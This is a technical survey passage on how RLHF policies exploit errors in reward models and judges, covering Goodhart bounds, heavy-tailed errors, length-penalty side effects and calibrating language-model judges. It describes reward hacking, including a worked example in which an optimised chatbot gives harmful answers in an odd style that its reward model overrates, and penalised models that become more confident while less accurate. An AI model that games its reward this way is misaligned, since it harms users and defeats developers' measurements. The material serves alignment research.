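They measure a policy's failure by its *regret*, the gap between it and the best possible policy as a share of the gap between the best and the worst. A data distribution D is safe for an error ε and a regret L if optimising any reward model whose average error under D is at most ε (as a fraction of the goal's range) always gives a policy with regret below L. If D gives every combination of state and action some probability, a small enough ε makes it safe. It is sufficient that

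ε < (1/√2) · (1 − γ) · (range of J / range of G) · D_min · L.

Here J is a policy's total discounted reward, γ is the discount factor, and D_min is the probability of the rarest combination. The factors in γ and the ranges multiply to at most 1, so the permitted error is always smaller than D_min. A reward model for text can't realistically meet this limit, because an answer of 100 tokens, each with a 50% chance, has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. Fluri and colleagues show that the formula is tight to within a factor of √2, so it can't be loosened much.

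The failure is easy to construct. In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri describes a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. The example also includes a harmful answer written in an odd style, with a cat emoji in place of every space. The figures below are invented.

| Answer | Share of data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.600 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful, ordinary style | 0.395 | 0 | 0 |
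| Harmful, odd style | 0.005 | 0 | 1.5 |

The reward model's average error is 0.005 × 1.5 = 0.0075, or less than 1% of the range. Yet a policy that maximises the learned reward gives the harmful answer in the odd style every time, which is the worst possible result. In general, a distribution is unsafe whenever some policy has regret of at least L and everything that policy does has a combined probability below ε in the data.

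Collecting different data may not help. If a hundred harmful styles have no answers in common, at least one of them must make up 1% of the data or less, whatever mix the developer chooses. Fluri and colleagues prove that no data distribution is safe when there are at least 1/ε bad policies that never overlap.

### What a KL penalty adds

A penalty protects the chatbot in the table. With λ = 0.5, switching entirely to the odd style would cost 0.5 × log(200) = 2.6 points for a gain of half a point over refusing, and the best policy under the penalty uses it only 2% of the time. But if the style is ten times rarer, the reward model can overrate it ten times as much with the same average error. The learned reward is then 15 and the penalty is 0.5 × log(2,000) = 3.8 points, so the policy switches almost completely. A rarer answer leaves room for an error that grows like 1/q, where q is its share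 of the data, while the KL penalty grows only like log(1/q). (The χ² penalty from the simulator experiments would just prevent this switch, if the developer knew the true correlation.)

Fluri and colleagues prove a version of this for RLHF, where the preference data come from the reference policy and a KL penalty discourages the trained policy from moving away from it. The data are unsafe if the reference policy assigns every answer a nonzero probability and, for every prompt, assigns some bad answer a low enough probability. Language models easily meet both conditions.

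These worst-case results show that a bad reward model with low error exists, but not that training is likely to find it, and Fluri regards them as only weak evidence about current systems. They do mean that a developer cannot infer from low test error alone that the optimised policy is good, with or without a KL penalty. The developer needs some further reason to think that the errors on rare answers are small.

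### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies how large those errors can become. As before, the proxy is the goal plus a discrepancy, M = G + ξ. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of a value above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. The paper proves that when the reference policy's scores on M are heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high average scores and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

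The proof shifts a small amount of probability to answers with extremely high scores. Suppose an answer from the reference policy scores above t with probability 1/t³, so scores above a million have probability 10⁻¹⁸. A new policy that produces such scores once in 100,000 answers raises its average score by about 10 points or more, with a KL divergence of only about 10⁻⁵ × log(10¹³), or 0.0003. If the tail were exponential, with probability e^(−t), the same change would require a divergence of about 10. When the heavy tail comes from the discrepancy and the goal is light-tailed, the new policy's answers are on average no better than before, since nearly all of them are unchanged. A limit on KL does not rule out this policy, though training will not necessarily find it.

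If G and ξ are instead independent and both light-tailed, and G has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty raises the average goal without limit. But independence is a strong assumption, and errors that only average zero at every level of quality are not enough. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, quality is a standard Gaussian, and the score is wrong only for answers within one standard deviation of the mean, where it has a large Gaussian error. The highest scores then go to those middling answers. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of average quality as zero, but it is one standard deviation above the mean, because the better middling answers still tend to score higher. In either case, average quality does not rise without limit.

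Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores for ordinary generated text looked roughly Gaussian, and those for random tokens were consistent with light tails, though one plot was ambiguous. A search for high-scoring strings found nothing dangerous. Using the best one 1% of the time would have added 13 units of KL divergence for a gain of about 0.02 points. So heavy tails probably did not cause the curves that Gao and colleagues found. Kwa and colleagues suspect instead that error and quality are statistically dependent, with the largest errors tending to occur on bad answers.

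In the heavy-tailed example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, the discrepancy between the score and the goal is not independent of the goal. If it were, selecting for extreme scores would only return the goal to its old average. In their example, the goal falls roughly in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where m is the score threshold and a larger b means a lighter tail. Because a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster, checking the tail's thickness does not remove the need to know which answers are in it.

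Maier, Maier and David (2025) conclude in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers cannot locate the breaking point in advance, and argue for a limit on how far anyone optimises general-purpose AI. Their conclusion about the breaking point is too strong for the synthetic experiments, where a curve fitted to early measurements predicted later ones. But those measurements were of the gold score, so a developer would need trusted labels on the policy's own answers to make the same kind of prediction.

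### Benchmark scores and trained policies

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a public benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) introduces a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of which require the reward model to pick the one correct answer out of four, and tests whether scores on it predict anything useful.

In best-of-n sampling, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87, across 113 reward models, with the quality of the answers each model selected from 16 samples. The samples came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The team also used 17 reward models to train that same policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Before this training, the policy's average score on the test tasks was 54.1. The table's two right-hand columns average different sets of tasks, so scores are comparable only within a column.

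| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-based, similar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu-based, reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu-based, other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The benchmark identified the models that the team had deliberately spoiled. Among the other 14, higher scores went with worse trained policies (a correlation of about −0.7). Much of this correlation comes from the three Llama-based models, which had the highest benchmark scores and were best at choosing among 16 samples, but barely improved the policy. Within the first row, a 19-point gap on the benchmark made almost no difference to the result. The earlier *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) also found a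 negative correlation between top models' scores on the original RewardBench and the results of training.

Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. The two lineages in their PPO test, Tulu 3 and Llama Instruct, are closely related, since both descend from the Llama 3.1 8B base model. The test did not include more distant families, because a reward model that splits text into different tokens than the policy does is hard to combine with it.

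It is unclear why lineage matters. The Llama-based models could judge Tulu's ordinary answers, as the best-of-16 results show, but choosing from 16 samples keeps the policy within a KL divergence of 1.8 from where it started. Training can move it much further, so it may have reached answers that those models overrated. Or the models may have scored the policy's answers so similarly that it had little to learn from. The team also found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model. These measurements don't separate the explanations, and doing so would require trusted labels for the trained policies' answers at several points in training. The team recommends applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own base model instead of downloading the top-scoring model.

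### Whose preferences, and on which answers?

Preference data often have hidden causes, which the base diagram omits. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) considers users who write their own prompts and then judge the answers. Medical experts ask specialised questions and like technical answers, so expertise (C) affects both the prompt (C → X) and the preference (C → G).

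This does no harm if only the policy changes, because fixing the prompt closes the path S → A ← X ← C → G, and the reward model correctly averages over the people who ask each question. Problems arise when different people begin to ask the same questions. The selection node then points at C, and the path S → C → G stays open even when the prompt and answer are fixed. For example, laypeople who ask an expert's question will get the jargon that experts preferred. Randomly assigning prompts to labellers removes the arrow from C to X, though people may still disagree about the answers.

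Overlap can fail even when only the policy changes. A reward model generalises to new texts through features such as truthfulness or tone, and every combination of these features needs to occur in the data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They defined the true reward as a quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and varied the correlation between the two features in the training data. The test pairs had either the same correlation as the training data or a negative one.

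| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

On an ordinary test set, accuracy would fall by less than two points from top to bottom, but on the unfamiliar combinations it falls by almost seven. A policy that learns to follow instructions at the expense of truth would produce exactly those combinations. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63.

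Another experiment combined both problems. In a well-known dataset from Anthropic, some labellers asked for help and judged helpfulness, while others tried to provoke harmful replies and judged harmlessness. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar added synthetic labels for the swapped cases, in which each group judges the other's conversations. When each aim appeared in training only with its own type of prompt, all three designs they tried had accuracy below 55% on the swapped cases, barely better than guessing. Including some swapped cases in training helped every design. Giving each aim its own output helped further, as did training the network to discard information that revealed the aim. But these designs require a record of each labeller's aim, which real datasets seldom include.

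They therefore recommend changing how developers collect preferences. Developers could assign prompts at random, ask labellers for their reasons, and deliberately write answers that separate features which usually occur together, such as a truthful answer that ignores the instructions. This creates overlap before a policy produces such answers, but makes the data more expensive. These changes can cover only features that someone has thought to vary.

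## A length penalty that moves the error elsewhere

When developers find that a reward model favours an irrelevant feature, they can correct the score instead of collecting new data. They usually correct for length, because raters tend to prefer longer answers and reward models learn to score those answers too highly. The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount per token. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) objects that this assumes a linear relation between length and reward. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) instead fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) retrains the reward model on pairs of answers with similar content but different lengths, or similar lengths but different content.

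In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue that correcting for one feature can move the problem to another. Once a policy can no longer raise its reward by writing more, training may push it towards another feature that the reward model scores too highly. They call this *reward bias substitution*.

### Zero by construction

Describe each answer by a few measurable features φ₁, φ₂ and so on, such as its length and how confident it sounds. The reward model's *linear reliance* on these features is the set of coefficients g₁, g₂, … from a linear regression of its score M on the features, across the validated answers. To correct for length, φ₁, a developer subtracts its contribution:

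M′ = M − g₁ · φ₁.

If the developer regresses M′ on the same features across the same answers, the coefficient on length is exactly zero and the others are unchanged. This follows from how regression works and would hold for any reward model, so checking the validated answers for length bias confirms only that the developer did the subtraction correctly.

The length coefficient can differ between sets of answers. Suppose the score rises by one point between 100 and 200 tokens and then levels off. If the validated answers are split equally between 100, 200 and 300 tokens, the regression gives a slope of half a point per 100 tokens. After the correction, answers of 200 tokens score half a point more than answers of 100 or 300. The overall slope is now zero, but a policy that writes 100 or 300 tokens can still raise its score by moving towards 200.

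In the selection diagram, training changes only how the policy writes answers, so the corrected score of any one answer stays the same. The coefficient does not carry over because it summarises a population of answers, which training changes. Lamparth and colleagues cite an example from research on direct alignment, where the trained policy implies a reward. That reward correlated only weakly with length on the original preference data, but substantially on answers the trained policy wrote.

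### The training experiment

Lamparth and colleagues tested the effect of a length correction during training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a strong open reward model. They used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from each answer's score, and ran each setting with four random seeds for 600 steps, with the usual KL penalty.

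They then asked the trained models 1,000 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset and had each model state the probability that its answer was right. The AUROC in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer came with higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam.

| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
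|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Confidence–correctness AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The penalty shortened the answers, and multiple-choice accuracy held steady. But with the stronger penalty, the models got many more trivia questions wrong, while their answers sounded slightly more confident. Training without a penalty had no such effect, so the penalty was responsible. The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain, with a 95% interval at the stronger penalty of 0.29 to 0.52. At the weaker penalty, the changes in confidence and accuracy were hard to distinguish from noise.

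The result that Lamparth and colleagues describe as overconfidence is mostly lost accuracy. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 19 percentage points, from 24 to 43. Falling accuracy accounts for 15 of those points and rising confidence for four.

Their explanation is that hedging adds words and reward models give it lower scores, so a policy that drops its hedges uses fewer tokens and may also score higher. The claim about reward models has some independent support. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured biases in five strong reward models and found that problems with length, flattery and overconfidence had persisted despite earlier attempts to fix them. But the training experiment did not test whether the reward model gave higher scores to confidence in the trained policy's own answers, or whether the penalised models refused more questions.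 It is therefore better evidence that the penalty did harm than that this explanation is correct.

The experiment also covers only one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts. In earlier work that Lamparth and colleagues cite, a similar penalty on three other models left a different problem, over-cautious refusals. So a developer who applies a length penalty cannot assume that confidence is the feature to watch.

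### Classifying the outcome

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing two policies, one trained on the original score and one trained on the corrected score. They check whether the goal rose or fell and whether the average of any other irrelevant feature changed.

| Effect on the goal | No other irrelevant feature changes | Another irrelevant feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
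| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A length penalty can overcorrect because the developer subtracted too much, or because length carried real information about quality. Applying only part of the correction helps distinguish these causes. If a partial correction improves results on the goal, the full correction was too large.

The class can also depend on which validated answers the developer used to estimate the correction. In a simulation with a curved score, Lamparth and colleagues lowered the average of the targeted feature in the validated answers by 1.5 standard deviations and changed nothing else. This changed the estimated coefficient from 1.0 to −1.4 and the class from harmful substitution to contaminated success. They compare this to transportability but do not use its formal tools.

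The training experiment counts as harmful substitution only if stated confidence is irrelevant to accuracy. The paper defines a feature as irrelevant if it gives no information about the goal once the prompt and the other features are fixed. Stated confidence predicted which answers were correct, with an AUROC of 0.72 before the penalty, but that figure compares answers to different questions. Lamparth and colleagues assume that confidence is irrelevant. If it is relevant, the same results, including the models' loss of accuracy, would count as overcorrection.

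### Four policies that no validation score can separate

Theorem 3.9, the central result, fixes the reward model, the correction, the goal, the list of features, the validated distribution and the strength λ of the KL penalty. With these fixed, there are four reference policies (the policies from which training starts) for which the same correction leads to success, contaminated success, harmful substitution and overcorrection respectively. Any score a developer computes from the validated answers is the same in all four cases, because its inputs are the same. Knowing the true value of the goal for every validated answer does not distinguish the cases, and neither does adding test questions or features.

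In the proof, an answer consists of three numbers, which we can call length, confidence and quality. The goal is quality, and the reward model's score is the sum of all three. In the validated distribution, the three are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. Each has a regression coefficient of 1, so subtracting the length term leaves a corrected score of confidence plus quality.

The reference policies also produce Gaussian features with mean 0 and variance 1, but their features are correlated in different ways. If training reaches the exact optimum for a score with coefficients c, the features' averages move to Σc/λ, where Σ is the matrix of correlations in the reference policy's answers. The correction changes c from (1, 1, 1) to (0, 1, 1). Hence

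change in average confidence = −(correlation of length and confidence) / λ,

change in average quality = −(correlation of length and quality) / λ.

The table gives the four cases with λ = 1. The third case uses a correlation of 0.25 between length and quality, but any small positive correlation would work.

| Correlation of length and confidence | Correlation of length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
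|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Correcting for length raises quality if a policy's longer answers tend to be worse, but lowers it if they tend to be better. In the first case, rewarding length was lowering quality. The validated answers don't show which is true of the policy, because length and quality are independent in them.

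Because the score in this proof is exactly linear, the corrected score does not rely on length for any policy. The outcomes differ only because length correlates with different things in different policies' answers. So a correction can fail even when the coefficient carries over, and a curved score like the one in the earlier example adds another way to fail.

The word "substitution" is misleading for the third case. Confidence falls even though the reward model over-rewards it, so the correction has reduced a second bias. This counts as substitution because the definition includes changes in either direction. The theorem's proof would also work if the correlation between length and confidence were −0.5, in which case confidence would rise by 0.5, as one would expect from the training experiment.

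### When the reference policy is known

The theorem applies only to scores that leave out the reference policy. Public leaderboard scores leave it out by design, because developers training different policies all use the same number. This fits RewardBench 2's finding that policies trained with high-scoring reward models could still be poor if they came from a different lineage than the reward model. But a developer usually knows which policy they are about to train.

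In the proof, the validated distribution gives some probability to every answer that the four policies might produce, so overlap holds. The earlier transport formula then gives the goal's average under any policy whose probabilities are known. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this for the case where the validated answers come from the reference policy and λ is known. The developer can then weight each answer by exp(M/λ) to imitate training on the original score, and by exp(M′/λ) to imitate training on the corrected one, rescaling the weights within each prompt. Comparing the goal's average under the two weightings shows which class the correction belongs to.

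This works only if training does not move the policy far. Suppose the reference policy matches the validated distribution in the proof. With λ = 1, training on the original score gives 1 + χ² = e³, or about 20, so a thousand labelled answers are worth about 50 fresh ones. With λ = 0.5, 1 + χ² is e¹², or about 163,000, and the same thousand answers are worth less than one fresh answer. The weights also describe the exactly optimal policy, which real training may not reach.

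Benchmarks that use only rankings also fail to detect changes in the scale of the scores, even when the reference policy is fixed. Doubling every score leaves the rankings unchanged but affects training in the same way as halving λ. A correction usually changes the spread of the scores, so ranking accuracy can stay constant while the trained policy changes. Developers can check for this by comparing the standard deviation of the scores before and after the correction.

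### Measuring the trained policies

Theorem 3.10, the positive counterpart, shows that measuring the goal and every listed feature on the answers of both trained policies is enough to determine the class of the outcome. The proof is short because the classes are defined by exactly these quantities. The theorem matters in practice because of its requirements, which are trusted measurements of the goal on new answers and a list of irrelevant features to watch.

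A correction that passes is certified only for the features on the list, so Lamparth and colleagues recommend claiming only "no substitution within the measured panel". They suggest tracking at least length, confidence and flattery, with at least two reference policies of different lineages. Flattery showed no clear change in their experiment, so they would have missed the rise in confidence if they had tracked only length and flattery. The classes also depend on averages, so a policy that became overconfident on half its answers and equally underconfident on the rest would pass.

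The list is necessary because developers normally measure another proxy, not the goal itself. If they could measure the goal, a rise in it would be enough to show that the correction helped. A team that used MMLU to measure quality would have concluded that the length penalty did no harm. Watching other features gives developers some chance of noticing a problem that their measure of quality doesn't detect.

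### Two published corrections on five reward models

Lamparth and colleagues re-tested two published length corrections in best-of-64 sampling from a small Llama model. The first was the smooth-curve method from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*. The second, from Fein and colleagues, finds the direction in the reward model's activations that separates long from short answers to the same prompt, and removes that direction.

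On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, the smooth-curve correction reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers to all prompts. But best-of-64 sampling compares only answers to the same prompt, and among those the average size rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.

The two measures can disagree because some prompts call for longer answers than others. Suppose essay requests get long, high-scoring answers and single-fact requests get short, low-scoring ones. Score then rises with length across prompts, even if length has no effect on score within either kind of request. A correction that removes the overall trend will penalise the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

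The table shows the within-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval and how often, adjusted for length, a judge preferred the answers chosen with each correction to those chosen without it.

| Reward model | Correlation, original | Smooth curve | Activation direction | Win rate, smooth curve | Win rate, activation direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
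| Allen Institute Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The smooth-curve correction made the chosen answers slightly worse for two reward models and slightly better for two. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it erred in the opposite direction and left all five reward models biased towards longer answers. With the Allen Institute model, the share of correct solutions fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

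This supports Theorem 3.9 less than it may appear to. A developer could have found the leftover bias without training anything, by computing the correlation within prompts from validation answers. But that correlation would not have predicted the results. The Skywork Qwen 0.6B model had the largest leftover correlation under the smooth-curve method and the best win rate. The Allen Institute model had almost no leftover correlation under the activation method and the worst win rate. Someone had to check the answers a correction selected to learn whether it helped.

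The activation method did better overall, improving four of the five reward models. Fein and Lamparth co-authored both the method and the re-test, and the team ran the competing method at one setting without tuning it for each reward model. The re-test tracked no feature except length, so the failures could be either overcorrection or substitution.

### What thirty published works measured

Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 works on correcting reward models or preference training, and found none with enough evidence to certify success:

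- Five had at least one setting where the goal fell, though for two of these the evidence comes from the re-test.
- Twelve reported better results from the policy but did not measure a full list of other features.
- Thirteen did not measure or isolate the correction's effect on the goal under a trained policy.

None of the 30 measured stated confidence on the trained policy's answers.

A correction can work without meeting this strict standard. Kim and colleagues are among the twelve, but their policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 19% to 37%, with shorter answers. This is direct evidence that the policy's own outputs improved, which a benchmark score for the reward model could not have provided. The result comes from one model family, has no estimate of uncertainty, and does not show whether the policy also became more confident or more flattering.

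## Language-model judges checked against a small sample of trusted labels

A developer can estimate the quality of a new policy's own answers without labelling all of them. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Eddie Landesberg and Manjari Narayan use a cheap language model, the *judge*, to score every answer. They also use a small number of *trusted labels*, which are direct but expensive measurements of the goal, such as expert ratings. They use labels on an old policy's answers to learn how to convert scores into expected quality, and labels on a new policy's answers to test whether that conversion still works.

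### The surrogate index

The method adapts an idea from economics. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines two datasets to estimate the long-term effects of programmes such as job training without waiting years for the results. The first comes from an experiment and records who received the treatment and their short-term outcomes. The second records short-term and long-term outcomes, but not who received the treatment. The *surrogate index* is the average long-term outcome in the second dataset among people with given short-term outcomes and background. The difference in average index between treated and untreated people in the experiment is an estimate of the long-term effect.

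Suppose smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In the separate dataset, the graduation rate is 0.5 percentage points higher for each extra point in mathematics and 0.3 percentage points higher for each extra point in reading. The estimated effect on the graduation rate is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6 percentage points.

This calculation needs three assumptions:

- no unrecorded cause affects both who received the treatment in the experiment and how they fared;
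- among people with the same short-term outcomes and background, treatment has no further association with the long-term outcome, which is Prentice's criterion;
- people with the same short-term outcomes and background have the same long-term prospects in both datasets.

Randomisation ensures the first. The second is untestable here because neither dataset contains both the treatment and the long-term outcome. Athey and colleagues could check their result for a Californian job-training programme because they had complete data. They used the first six quarters of outcomes in Riverside, and the relation between early and late outcomes at three other sites, to produce an estimate close to the programme's actual effect over nine years. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices (2024)* warns that a hidden cause of both early and late outcomes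 can bias the index even when the treatment affects the late outcomes only through the early ones.

### Score and label as parallel measurements

Landesberg and Narayan's diagram is the base diagram for a trained policy, with the trusted label in place of the goal. The score and the label both measure the same response, as a rough thermometer and an accurate one might measure the same room. Dashed lines from the policy and the wider environment show where the relation between score and label may change.

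According to the paper, calibration carries over when no selection mechanism directly affects the label, given the prompt, the answer and the score. That condition is too weak for the paper's calibrator, which receives only the score and the answer's length. P(G|M) generally does not carry over to a new policy for the same reason.

Unlike the economists, Landesberg and Narayan can test the key assumption for each new policy. A trusted label for a new answer is expensive, but they can get one without waiting nine years.

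### Calibration, audit and decision

Calibration starts with trusted labels, on a scale from 0 to 1, for a random sample of the old policy's answers. *Isotonic regression* then finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the judge's score rises. If answers that score 60, 70 and 80 have labels of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6, the last two labels are out of order, so both answers get their average, 0.7. This pooling keeps the average prediction equal to the average label. Landesberg and Narayan recommend first combining score and length in a flexible regression, then applying the isotonic step to the result, so a long answer can get a lower prediction than a short one with the same score.

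The new policy answers the prompts, the judge scores its answers, and the average of f, the calibrated prediction of each answer's trusted label, estimates the policy's quality. For the audit, the developer obtains the trusted label G for a random sample of these answers and subtracts f from each label. The mean of these residuals estimates E_π′[G − f], the entire error of the calibrated estimate. Unlike the covariance formula for the same error, the audit needs neither density ratios nor overlap. A t-test checks whether the mean residual differs from zero, with a stricter threshold if several policies are tested.

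If the test finds no difference, the developer keeps the calibration for that policy. Otherwise, they fit a new calibration with the policy's own labels, rely on trusted labels alone, or do not state the policy's level. Adding the mean residual to the estimate would correct the average, but Landesberg and Narayan prefer recalibration. They also advise against stating a level when more than 5% of the new scores fall outside the labelled range and the curve is flat at its ends.

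### Ranking policies and stating their level

Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the mean residuals of two policies. The true difference in quality is the estimated difference plus δ₁ − δ₂. Estimating a policy's level correctly requires its mean residual to be zero. Ranking two policies correctly requires only that adding δ₁ − δ₂ doesn't change the sign of the estimated difference, so a judge that overscores both by the same amount still ranks them correctly. For example, in *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), which compares compressed language models for finance, switching judges raised absolute scores by four to fifteen points, but every significant calibration contrast kept its direction.

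Rankings fail when a judge errs differently for different models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studies judges that mark each answer right or wrong. Sensitivity is the share of right answers that the judge marks right, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it marks wrong. A standard correction from epidemiology is

accuracy = (share marked right + specificity − 1) / J,

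where J = sensitivity + specificity − 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by J magnifies mistakes, fourfold when J is 0.25.

Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro exam. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. The judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared calibration put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. A different estimator, which used labels from each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points. In mathematics, where the models were nearly tied, the shared calibration again produced a confident but false deficit for Gemma, although the data showed no clear difference in J between the models.

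The epidemiological correction assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, while Landesberg and Narayan's assumes that a given score keeps the same average label. Training against a judge can break both assumptions. Landesberg and Narayan compared the two corrections on human preferences between pairs of answers. When they changed the share of positive labels in the calibration data from about half to 30% or 70%, their estimates were off by 0.14, while the other correction's were off by at most 0.007. When the shares matched, their confidence intervals were nine times narrower than the other correction's.

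### The benchmark

The main test used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. The base policy was Llama 3.3 70B. Three other policies were the same model with a new random seed, with a different system prompt, and with instructions to confuse and mislead the user. The fourth was the larger Llama 3.1 405B. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge. GPT-5, which cost about sixteen times as much, supplied a trusted label for every answer, so Landesberg and Narayan could compare each estimate with the average of all the trusted labels. They varied the number of prompts and let the calibrator use between 5% and 100% of the labels.

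| | Policy pairs in the right order | Typical error in level | 95% intervals that contain the true level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge score | 90.9% | 0.083 | 0% |
| Calibrated on score | 91.8% | 0.022 | 93.9% |
| Calibrated on score and length | 94.4% | 0.026 | 95.6% |

The coverage figures for the calibrated scores come from a corrected rerun reported in the documentation of the accompanying software, *CJE*. When the method used all the prompts and had labels for 5% of the base policy's answers (about 250), it ordered 99% of pairs correctly, at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything.

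Calibration improved the estimated levels much more than the rankings. The raw score already ordered 91% of pairs correctly, partly because four of the ten pairs included the deliberately unhelpful policy, which was far worse than the others. Intervals around the raw score never contained the true level because they allowed for sampling noise but not for the judge's bias. Intervals that corrected for bias but ignored uncertainty in the fitted calibration curve contained the true level only 15% to 52% of the time. The error and coverage columns exclude the unhelpful policy.

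That policy failed the audit with a mean residual of −0.31, while the other three new policies passed. Its calibrated estimate was about 0.48, compared with about 0.75 for the others, so its true level was near 0.17. It came last either way, and only its level was badly wrong. (The paper calls 0.48 the "corrected" value, but then the uncorrected estimate would have been 0.79 and the policy would have come first, which the ranking results rule out.)

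A second experiment used programming problems, with unit tests as the trusted labels and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. A deliberately buggy policy failed the audit with a mean residual of −0.28, and GPT-4o-mini's own code failed with −0.065. Landesberg and Narayan attribute the second failure to the model judging its own code. A weak judge could also explain it, more simply. The judge could barely tell working code from broken code (J was 0.05), and calibrating such a judge yields roughly the base rate for any policy. GPT-4o-mini's code passed 80.9% of the tests, so a residual of −0.065 means the calibrated score had predicted 87.4%, exactly the base policy's pass rate. The two policies that passed the audit had pass rates of 87.2% and 87.4%, so a constant prediction of 87.4% would have passed too. When a new policy is about as good as the old one, passing the audit is little evidence that the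 judge can recognise quality.

### Why reweighting old answers failed

Landesberg and Narayan also tried to evaluate each policy from the base policy's logs alone, by weighting every logged answer by its density ratio w. A common check on such weights is the *effective sample size*, (Σw)² / Σw², which is roughly n/(1 + χ²). It was below 1% of the logs for every policy except the reseeded copy. After they smoothed the weights by making them depend only on the judge's score, it rose to between 82% and 99%, but the reweighted estimates ranked only 47% of pairs of policies correctly, about the same as guessing.

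Smoothing evens out the weights without adding any answers of the kind that the new policy writes. Let T be a set of answers typical of the new policy, and let α and β be the shares of the new and old policies' answers that fall in T. The average weight inside T must be α/β, so the average squared weight there is at least (α/β)². Since T makes up a share β of the logs, it contributes at least α²/β to the overall average of w². With n logged answers, the standard error is therefore at least

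σ · α/√(βn) · √(1 + χ²_T),

where σ is the smallest amount of label noise for any fixed answer in T, and χ²_T measures how differently the two policies distribute their answers within T.

Landesberg and Narayan chose T to contain 90% of the new policy's answers. When the new policy was the reseeded copy, T also contained 80% of the logged answers, but it contained only 19% for the larger model, 26% for the unhelpful policy and 49% for the alternative prompt. For these last three policies, the bound is 24 to 61 times the standard error that the same number of equally noisy fresh answers would give. At those ratios, the 4,961 logged answers give only as much precision as between one and nine fresh ones.

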